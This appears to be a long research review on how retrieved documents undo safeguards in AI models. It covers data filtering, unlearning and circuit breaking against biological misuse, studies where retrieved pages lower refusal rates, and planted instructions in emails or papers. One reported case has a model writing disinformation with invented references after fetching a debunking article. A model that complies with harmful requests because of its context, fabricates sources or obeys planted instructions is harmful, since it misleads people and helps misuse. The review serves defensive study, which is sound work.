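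Suppose a patch takes 40 days to reach most machines and an attacker needs 10 days to build an exploit from it, leaving those machines exposed for 30 days. If an agent cuts the attacker's time to one day, the exposure grows to 39 days. Making the attacker even faster can add at most one more day, so any large further change has to come from defenders. If agents also help maintainers test and adapt the patch so that it reaches most machines in 20 days, the exposure falls to 19 days, compared with 30 before either side had agents.

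That argument is about what could happen, and the evidence for it is incomplete. The experiments measured how often an agent could attack or reproduce a flaw, not whether an organisation with such an agent installed patches sooner. A defender also has to repair every important system without breaking it, while an attacker may need only one that is still vulnerable.

The kernel results suggest that writing less informative commit messages would only partly slow attackers down. Without any messages, the stronger setup still reproduced 39% of the vulnerabilities, and it succeeded on six of the 13 whose messages had never mentioned a problem that anyone could trigger. Vague messages would also make it harder for maintainers to recognise urgent repairs. Maintainers have already overlooked some kernel patches, leaving other versions without them for more than half a year.

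## What documents restore when biological knowledge is left out of training

Some developers have tried to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of their models by leaving it out of the training data. A model that never learned how to make a virus more infectious can't explain it from memory, even to someone who gets past its refusals. But an agent with access to documents can read published papers, which contain some of what the developer left out.

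### Filtering before training and unlearning after it

Developers have two ways to produce a model that lacks certain knowledge. In data filtering, they remove documents on the subject before training. In unlearning, they change the weights of a trained model to remove the knowledge. Unlearning takes far less compute because it doesn't require training a new model, but the knowledge often stays in the weights in some hidden form, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

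That weakness matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody can recall a downloaded model or stop its new owner from training it further. The developer of a closed model, by contrast, runs it on its own servers and can check requests and answers there.

Many developers say they filter their training data, but few explain exactly what they remove. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for specific harms to future models.

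Most researchers who study these methods use *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions. To keep the test from being a guide to making weapons, the questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Critics often object that knowledge matters little because materials and equipment are the real obstacle for an attacker. The benchmark's developers reply that automation and outsourcing may lower that obstacle, and that some knowledge helps people get around it.

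### How removed knowledge can return through the context

Unlearning began as a privacy method that let people withdraw their data from a trained model. Exact unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one trained without the data. A perfectly filtered model meets this standard automatically, so any limit on exact unlearning also applies to filtering.

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even exact unlearning can't stop a model from using knowledge that someone puts in its context. In the paper's example, a developer completely removes the concept of a tiger from a model that must not reason about tigers. The developer has to keep "cat", "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for permitted subjects such as cats and zebras. A user can then describe a big, striped cat under any name, and the model can reason about it again.

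In their notation, M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning, and X̂ is the forbidden material. The claim is that some prompt exists for which

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

so the second model, with the right text in front of it, gives roughly the answers that the first gave from memory. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning" and conclude that developers also have to filter what goes into a model and what comes out. They expect such filters to have limits too, since a harmless-looking question can be dangerous in combination with others.

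The paper contains no experiment, and its example is easy. A model can rebuild the concept of "tiger" from two words because it kept everything else it needed. A subject built on hundreds of findings would take much more text, and somebody would have to know which text to supply. Whether giving an agent a search tool makes filtering useless therefore depends on how much the filtered model has to read and how well it can use what it reads.

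### Training a model without the subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One model's training data was unfiltered, and the others' had biological threat material removed.

The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents had too few of these words to need further checking. A small classifier then judged the rest, so that an ordinary biology article could stay in even if it mentioned pathogens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

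The standard WMDP questions are a poor test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tested the models without showing them the options together, by comparing the probability each model assigned to each answer. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance. Filtering didn't noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

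The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers related to the missing subject, over about 10,000 steps, but the models still did much worse than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text, which quickly undid one of those safeguards, did not change the filtered models' scores.

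In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. The fine-tuning text was about 0.06% the size of the models' earlier training text, and one run took 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get, since creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test how text quality affects the result.

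They also tried to improve on filtering by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and mixing these versions into the last phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the false papers still taught them enough vocabulary to guess better.

### The same questions with and without the abstract

To test what documents restore, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in its context.

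When given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Filtering had kept the information out of the weights, but the filtered models could still read it in the abstract and pick the right answer.

Circuit breaking, a method applied after training, did prevent this. It trains small additions to the weights at several layers to keep the vectors these layers compute unchanged on harmless text, and to make them perpendicular to their original direction on dangerous text. This should make the information in the vectors for dangerous text unusable to later layers. The method disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the text comes from, so an abstract in the context no longer helps. O'Brien and colleagues also tested a variant that trains the model while disturbing its internal vectors, with broadly similar results.

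The table summarises how each defence did against the two kinds of attack, separately and together.

| Defence | Fine-tuning on the subject | Answer in the context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Mostly held | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed early | Held | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Mostly held | Held | Failed |

The combination of filtering and circuit breaking failed in the last column, presumably because fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and the filtered model could again use the documents it was given. This is a serious gap for an open-weight model, since an attacker can both fine-tune it and give it documents. The combination is more useful for a closed model, because the developer controls fine-tuning. The developer could also keep dual-use documents in a separate collection for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

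A high score on the open-book test shows only that the model can read a paragraph about the subject. Every answer was in the abstract the model was given, and the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert with the abstract would find trivial. The test didn't measure whether the model could find the right paper, combine it with twenty others, plan an experiment or work out why one had failed. On CL-bench, much stronger models received every document they needed and still failed most of the tasks.

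A filtered model might have particular trouble with such work because it lacks the background that helps an expert see which findings matter. Or it might do almost as well as an unfiltered one, as the tiger argument predicts, because general biology supplies most of that background. A test where each question can be answered from a single abstract can't show which is true. The models tested were also small and weren't trained to follow instructions, so their results provide little evidence about what a large filtered model could do as an agent.

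### Removing single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole article, even if only one paragraph is a problem. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They point out that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English web pages, and a document filter would probably have kept those pages.

Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping the rest of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version, the model read these tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

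The second version, token filtering, had the larger effect. A model trained on unfiltered text would need only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion weights. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both fractions shrank as the models grew. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and they answered ordinary health questions correctly a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

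All of these evaluations were closed-book, but it would be worth comparing the two versions with documents too. A model that read medical terms during training, even without learning to predict them, may have learned what they mean in a sentence, whereas a model that saw only placeholders would first encounter those terms in the document it was supposed to use.

### Suppressing a subject during training

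In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also trained the model against them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the removed documents, which made the model less likely to produce medical text.

The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, an attacker needs for fine-tuning before the model predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The third row is for the filtered model with an unlearning method applied after training.

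| Method | 113 million weights | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, suppression meant that the attack needed about 20 times as much text, and this advantage grew with model size. Yet 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of that model's training tokens. When tested on medical questions rather than on predicting medical text, the token-filtered model had also caught up by the end of the attack.

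These numbers seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering alone withstood training on 305 million tokens. The main reason is probably that the two results rely on different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, which takes little text, but answering a question about a particular finding requires knowing that finding. The unfiltered models were also small, which made their performance easier to match.

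Glarou and Jaggi's measurements were also closed-book. Suppression acts on how a model handles medical text in general, so in principle it could make the model worse at reading medical documents, as circuit breaking does. It could equally affect only what the model predicts without documents.

Filtering has been less durable in models trained on biological sequences than in those trained on ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning reversed its effects at relatively low cost. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, describes a similar result for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers fine-tuned it on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability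 to recognise variants that evade immunity.

### Whether a person could read the documents unaided

O'Brien and colleagues raise an objection to their own open-book test. If an agent can find dangerous papers with a search tool, a person can use the same tool and read them. The model then adds little, so filtering has still worked even though the model can answer the questions when given the documents.

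Early evidence supported this view. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the language models then available didn't meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what internet access already allowed. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a slight, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet. RAND, a research institute, ran a red-team exercise and found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a model.

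The objection depends on a search tool being nearly as good as having the answer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. All the novices could search the internet, but only some could also use models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

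In one of the eight sets, the researchers gave the human participants the key paper, so they mainly had to interpret it, while the models had to find suitable literature themselves. Zhang and colleagues expected this to shrink the models' advantage, but the overall figure of 4.16 doesn't show how large the advantage was on that set. The study was also fairly small, with 57 participants, and a few of them found some of the public test questions online.

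Models working alone often scored higher than beginners who used them. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the model doing work that a person with a search tool would have to do themselves.

Research tasks often require combining knowledge from several fields. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on problems that require both biology and programming, and the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One model wrote a program that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA successfully. A biologist can look up how to program the robot, but learning to do it takes much longer than reading the instructions.

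Knowledge of how to troubleshoot is even harder to look up, because papers mostly report what worked. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides this unwritten, or tacit, knowledge into several kinds. A model can do little to teach manual skills such as steady pipetting, which come only with practice. But people can put other kinds into words, including small adjustments that scientists rarely write down and knowledge spread across several specialities.

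The best model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory work went wrong. Chan and colleagues report that virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. Zhang and colleagues write that experts taking tests of this kind had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Searching evidently didn't give them most of the answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites the test as evidence that models draw on knowledge that virologists consider rare, but describes the wider evidence on biological risk as limited and contested.

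The objection therefore looks weak as a general claim about models and search. It may still hold for filtered models, because every model in these studies had learned biology in training. Suppose that beginners complete a task 10% of the time with the internet alone, 25% with a filtered model that can search, and 40% with the internet and an ordinary model. The objection is about the gap between 10% and 25%, and the benefit of filtering is the gap between 25% and 40%. The studies compared only the internet alone with the internet and an ordinary model, so they measured neither gap.

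There is some reason to expect a filtered model with access to documents to fall well short of an ordinary model. An ordinary model may have learned a laboratory trick that was never formally written up from many passing mentions in its training text. A filtered model would have to search for those mentions without knowing what it was looking for. Documents should restore published findings more easily than this kind of knowledge.

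### Trials in real laboratories

The largest laboratory trial found a much smaller benefit than the computer-based study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including videos, and one could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions.

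The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Too few people succeeded for the difference to be meaningful. Success rates were higher with models on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference in growing cells fell just short of statistical significance.

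Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate disadvantage to well over twice the success rate. People with models also got further on average, and their completion rates were higher at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

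The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main measure. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and chose the number of participants accordingly. At the observed rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The participants' records suggest why the models helped so little. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't tell. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what a healthy cell culture looks like. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40% of the group never uploaded a picture.

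A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more favourable but very uncertain result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 and the internet succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded either way, random assignment would put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26% of the time.

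The paper reports totals of four and three successes out of five after a second attempt, but its account of the internet group's second attempts adds up to only two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the final totals are hard to interpret.

While designing the pilot, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and hear. It repeatedly told people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Giving the model the equipment's manual would presumably have prevented this mistake, but the pilot didn't test whether such documents help.

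Both trials measured what a model adds for a person who already has access to documents, since both groups in each trial could read whatever they found online. Measuring what documents add to a model would require two groups whose models differ only in whether they can search. Testing filtering would require the same two groups with a filtered model.

Researchers disagree about how far the results apply to newer models. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, such trials understate the risk because current models can accurately guide a user through difficult virological work and tacit knowledge is less of a barrier than people assume. OpenAI's o1 dates from 2024. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial started with the models available in June 2025 and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks.

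## How retrieved documents change what a model refuses

In the open-book tests of filtered models, an abstract supplied knowledge that the model lacked. A document can also make a model agree to a request it would otherwise refuse. Let w be the probability that a model agrees to a harmful request, and c the probability that its answer then contains what the user wanted. The chance of a harmful answer is w · c, which is 5% when w = 0.1 and c = 0.5. A document that supplies the answer might raise c to 0.9 and the chance to 9%. A document that instead raises w to 0.4 would bring the chance to 20%, even if it gave the model no new information.

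### Eleven models with and without retrieval

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. Each model answered every question twice, once without retrieval and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest and an instruction to use only those paragraphs. The classifier Llama Guard 2 judged whether the answers were safe. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it.

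To check whether the search had found dangerous text, An and colleagues had two models judge the paragraphs. They counted a set of five as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
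| Llama 2 70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Nine of the eleven models gave unsafe answers more often with safe documents than with none. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate breaks down as

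0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

so about four fifths of its unsafe answers followed safe documents. An unsafe document did more damage when it turned up, but it turned up too rarely to explain the rise.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, one model was given a paragraph on why people deny climate change and how to respond, and used it to write a speech promoting denial. In other cases, the model added dangerous details from memory, although it was instructed to use only the documents.

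Gemma 7B appears slightly safer with documents, but it generally read them poorly. On harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on those questions (77.8%) and still rarely gave an unsafe answer, so a model can read well without refusing less.

A paragraph counted as "safe" even if one of the two judges flagged it, so the label is somewhat loose. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) later built 987 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles could answer. Some of the safe paragraphs may therefore have supplied more knowledge than the label suggests. The experiment with these paragraphs also changed the instruction along with the documents, so its results don't show which change weakened the refusals.

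### From no access to the open web

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion weights, first without retrieval, then as agents that could search Wikipedia, and finally as agents with access to the open web. Two of their four test sets measured bias and two measured harmfulness. The table averages the published scores over all five models. Both scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is better.

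| Measure | No access | Wikipedia | Open web (two agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused, % | 87 | 66 | 63–64 |
| Bias score | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.0–3.1 |
| Safety score | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Yu and colleagues describe a decline in safety as access broadens, but nearly all of it comes with the first step. In a further test with Llama 3.2 3B, a single retrieved document likewise caused most of the drop, and four rounds of search with ten documents each added little. Improving the search so that it found 50% of the relevant documents on a separate test, up from 17%, didn't make the agent less safe.

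They also compared the agents with "uncensored" versions of the four open models, modified to remove the tendency to refuse. They conclude that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than the uncensored models do without it. Measured by refusals, the Wikipedia agent was less safe in five of 16 comparisons, all on bias questions. On the harmful requests, every agent still refused more often than the uncensored version of its model, though sometimes only slightly.

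### Pages that argue against the request

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found that an agent often becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request after it fetches a safety warning. They paired 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, with 1,405 real, unaltered web pages. GPT-4 rated how relevant each page was to its request, and whether the page opposed the request or helped with it. Two people rechecked 300 of the ratings and mostly agreed with them.

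Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion weights then answered the requests under several conditions. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the model had | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Relevant page, already in the prompt | 2.47 |
| Relevant page, fetched by the model | 2.66 |
| Relevant page that opposes the request, fetched | 2.25 |
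| Relevant page that directly helps, fetched | 2.91 |
| Off-topic page, fetched | 1.72 |

The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% without a page to 47.1% with a relevant page that the model fetched. Putting the page directly in the prompt produced about four fifths of the increase in the average score, so most of the effect came from the text and the rest from the act of fetching. When the model fetched the page before it received the harmful request, the score was 2.44 instead of 2.66. Nawal and colleagues think a model is less likely to refuse a request it has already acted on.

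The off-topic pages make a good control because they covered three other kinds of misuse, and some gave detailed help with them. The average score with these pages was still close to the score with no page. Dangerous text in the context therefore weakened refusals only when it was about the same thing as the request.

Opposing pages raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, which Nawal and colleagues report as a 25% increase. That percentage means little because the scale starts at 1. The rise varied widely between models, averaging 0.70 points for the four Qwen models and 0.20 for the other four, and was statistically reliable in five of the eight. But for all four Qwen models, the published 95% interval doesn't contain the difference between the published averages, perhaps because the two calculations used different sets of requests.

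In one case, a model refused to write a piece of disinformation without a retrieved page. After it fetched an article that debunked the claim and contained nothing to support it, the model wrote the piece and invented references for it.

### Testing the explanations

Developers mostly train models to refuse questions that arrive alone, so An and colleagues suspect that safety training may not cover long prompts with source text. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model treats the request as a summarising task and stops evaluating whether to refuse it. A simpler possibility is that the documents supply knowledge the model lacked.

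Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed their benchmark to separate these possibilities. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models, each with 7 to 14 billion weights, under four conditions. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained the harmful information, which corresponds to w · c.

| Model | No documents | Page with the answer | On-topic pages without it | Random pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
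| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Pages with the answer had by far the largest effect, so supplying knowledge matters. Three automatic judges also rated whether the answers were harmful. By majority vote, on-topic pages without the answer clearly raised the rate of harmful answers only for Qwen 2.5 7B. Phi-4's rate rose slightly, and the other three models' rates stayed near or below their levels without documents.

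The apparent conflict with Nawal and colleagues may come from differences in models and instructions. Half of Nawal and colleagues' models belonged to the Qwen 2.5 family, where the effect was largest. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told the models to use only the documents, which lowers c when the documents lack the answer, so a model could have become more willing to help while having less information to give.

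The same instruction makes the results for random pages hard to interpret. Many models declined because a page about gardening didn't contain the answer, and those refusals would disappear once the search found a better page. The random pages could also be very short (one had 32 characters), so they are a weak test of whether length alone does harm.

Nawal and colleagues ran a better test of length on two Qwen models. They estimated the probability that the model's first word would begin a refusal, on requests where an opposing page had made the answer more harmful.

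| Text in the context | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Same page with its key terms replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated page of the same length | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The unrelated page was just as long, and the model fetched it in the same way, but refusals mostly recovered. They also recovered when the page still had its warnings but not the words that identified its subject. Neither the page's length nor the process of fetching it and answering can explain the drop in refusals by itself.

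The size of the drop is less certain. The paper used requests that had already shown the effect, which exaggerates it. Its measure also counts "I" as the start of a refusal, although a helpful answer can begin that way too. The paper reports using 50 requests that had shown the effect for each model, but only 26 of the 100 sampled for one model and 28 of the 100 sampled for the other had done so.

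The harmful details seem to have come largely from the models' own weights, and a page about the subject was enough to bring them out. Nearly 90% of the three-word sequences in the harmful answers didn't occur in the opposing page. Paraphrasing would explain some of this, but the answers were also usually closer in wording to what the same model wrote with its refusals disabled than to the page.

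Some evidence supports the idea that the model interprets its task differently. Yu and colleagues recovered roughly 40–55% of the lost refusals by adding instructions to consider safety before searching and again before answering. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a similar reminder helped all three models tested refuse harmful aims they had to infer from a long context. The reminder's effect on legitimate requests varied by model.

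Models can also carry out requests that they internally represent as harmful. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary conversation with a setting in which the model had tools and was told to use them. With tools, refusals fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points in eight open models, but harmful and harmless requests still produced distinguishable internal vectors. Agent-style instructions without tools made little difference. The tools were for taking actions rather than reading documents, so the result applies to retrieved documents only by analogy.

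A narrower version of the training-gap explanation fits best. A relevant document probably makes a harmful request look like routine work on that document, and safety training may include few examples of this kind. None of these studies tested this directly, which would require taking two copies of a model, training one to refuse harmful requests that come with relevant documents, and comparing them.

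Documents can also cause the opposite mistake. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that harmful text among the retrieved passages can make a model refuse a harmless question. In both cases, the surrounding text affects a decision that should depend mainly on the user's request.

### Newer models

The effect of opposing pages was much smaller in most of the closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested. The average score rose by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. Without a page, Claude Sonnet refused essentially every request, so its small rise started from a very low base. DeepSeek-V3 also showed the opposite timing result, doing worse when it fetched the page before the request.

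These models are from 2025 or earlier. Rodríguez and colleagues tested newer open models, including Gemma 4, but gave them tools for taking actions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. None of these experiments covers the leading models of autumn 2026, so they don't establish whether those models show the effect. The closed-model results give some reason to expect a small effect, but the Gemini scores suggest that some developers may not have solved the problem.

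Most of the experiments also supplied the page or told the agent to retrieve one, but a model that refuses before it searches never reads the page. When Nawal and colleagues let the agent decide whether to search, six of eleven models searched in response to at least 26.7% of the harmful requests, and ten did so for at least 5%.

### Planted documents

All of these pages were genuine, but someone can also alter a page, or add one to a collection, to give an agent false information or instructions. An agent may be allowed to read a document that it shouldn't trust. For example, a customer-service agent has to read incoming emails, but it should check their claims and ignore any instruction in them to send out other customers' data. Conversely, an agent may have no right to open a confidential personnel file, even if the file is entirely accurate.

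## Limiting what agents read and testing them with documents

An agent can use a document only if the author publishes it, a search provider indexes it, and the owner of the collection accepts the agent's query. Even then, a filter may remove the document from the results, or a classifier may block the answer the model writes from it. Limits on publication affect everyone who might want the document. Limits on queries and answers can depend on who is asking, but each protects only one company's product.

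### Publishing and indexing

Withholding a document keeps it from every reader and every model, but only if no copy is online yet. It also hurts honest readers the most, since they lose the document completely. O'Brien and colleagues published the models and code from *Deep Ignorance* but withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution. A milder option is to make readers apply for access, as researchers must for the biology papers used to build the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist.

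Withholding part of the information can have a moderate effect. In the Linux kernel tests, agents reproduced fewer flaws without the programmers' messages, but the patch alone was still often enough to reproduce a flaw.

A search provider can leave a document out of its index, but this hides it only from agents that use that index. Honest users may not notice the gap, because an agent that finds nothing may report that nothing exists. Leaving documents out is easy in a small collection, as CRAKEN's developers did with every write-up from the competition they used as a test. On the web, a document may have many copies. If a filter independently has a 90% chance of catching each of 20 copies, it has only a 12% chance of catching them all (0.9²⁰). A filter will usually treat exact copies alike, but it can miss a translation, summary or long quotation even when it catches the original.

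### Filtering results and answers

A results filter checks retrieved passages before they enter the context, but it can't remove what the model already knows. In the Wikipedia experiment by An and colleagues, most of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers followed safe paragraphs, so even a perfect filter would have made little difference. A filter should help more when the model never learned the subject and needs the document to answer.

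Limiting what agents read can hinder legitimate research, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same passage. Filtering out hidden instructions, however, takes almost nothing from an honest reader. Chan and colleagues warn that such instructions, embedded in papers, databases or tool results, can redirect a biology agent.

An output classifier checks the model's answer, so it works whether the dangerous part came from the weights, a search or a file the user pasted in. The rarer harmful requests are, the larger the share of blocked answers that are harmless. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that the classifier blocks 95% of the harmful answers and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 95 harmful answers and 9,999 harmless ones. Security teams and virologists would probably get most of the false alarms, because their ordinary work looks most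 like misuse.

O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers on a model's input to make attacks much less successful without stopping them all, and the same is probably true of classifiers on its output. Biological sequences add another difficulty. Chan and colleagues cite SPIKE-Bench, a test in which a model's refusals were a poor guide to how risky its protein sequences were. A classifier that screens ordinary language may also miss the danger in a protein sequence written as a string of letters.

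### A collection for trusted users

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering dual-use documents (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) out of a model's training data and putting them in a separate collection. The harness would let the model search that collection only when answering a trusted user.

If detailed knowledge is kept in restricted documents rather than in the model, someone without access to those documents gains little by getting past the model's refusals. The developer can also log queries, correct the documents and withdraw a user's access, which is much harder when the knowledge is in the weights.

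However, the developer has to control everything else that enters the context. An untrusted user could paste in a published paper or have the model find one with a web search. The collection therefore protects unpublished or obscure material much better than papers on the open web.

Trusted users may also get a weaker model, because reading about a subject may not work as well as learning it in training. The footnote includes no experiment, so the size of any loss is unknown. A developer that also used circuit breaking would have to switch it off for trusted users, because it stops the model from using the documents.

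The proposal fits hosted models because the developer runs the harness. With an open-weight model, anyone with a copy of the weights can run their own harness and connect it to any document collection. Chan and colleagues make the same point about monitoring, withdrawing access and screening outputs, which all require the developer to still control the model.

Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes careful selection of training data, which keeps some knowledge out of the weights, as currently the hardest safeguard to strip from a released model. It also estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so restricting a hosted model may only delay access to a capability.

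### Graded access in biology and security

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Data at higher levels could give a model more help in designing a dangerous pathogen.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
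| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species or escape detection | Users with a verified identity |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease and evade immunity or treatment | Approved uses only |
| 4 | How variants become worse than the known ones in these respects | Users who pass a screening first |

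At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to run on a closed system that holds the data, and only checked results would leave. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

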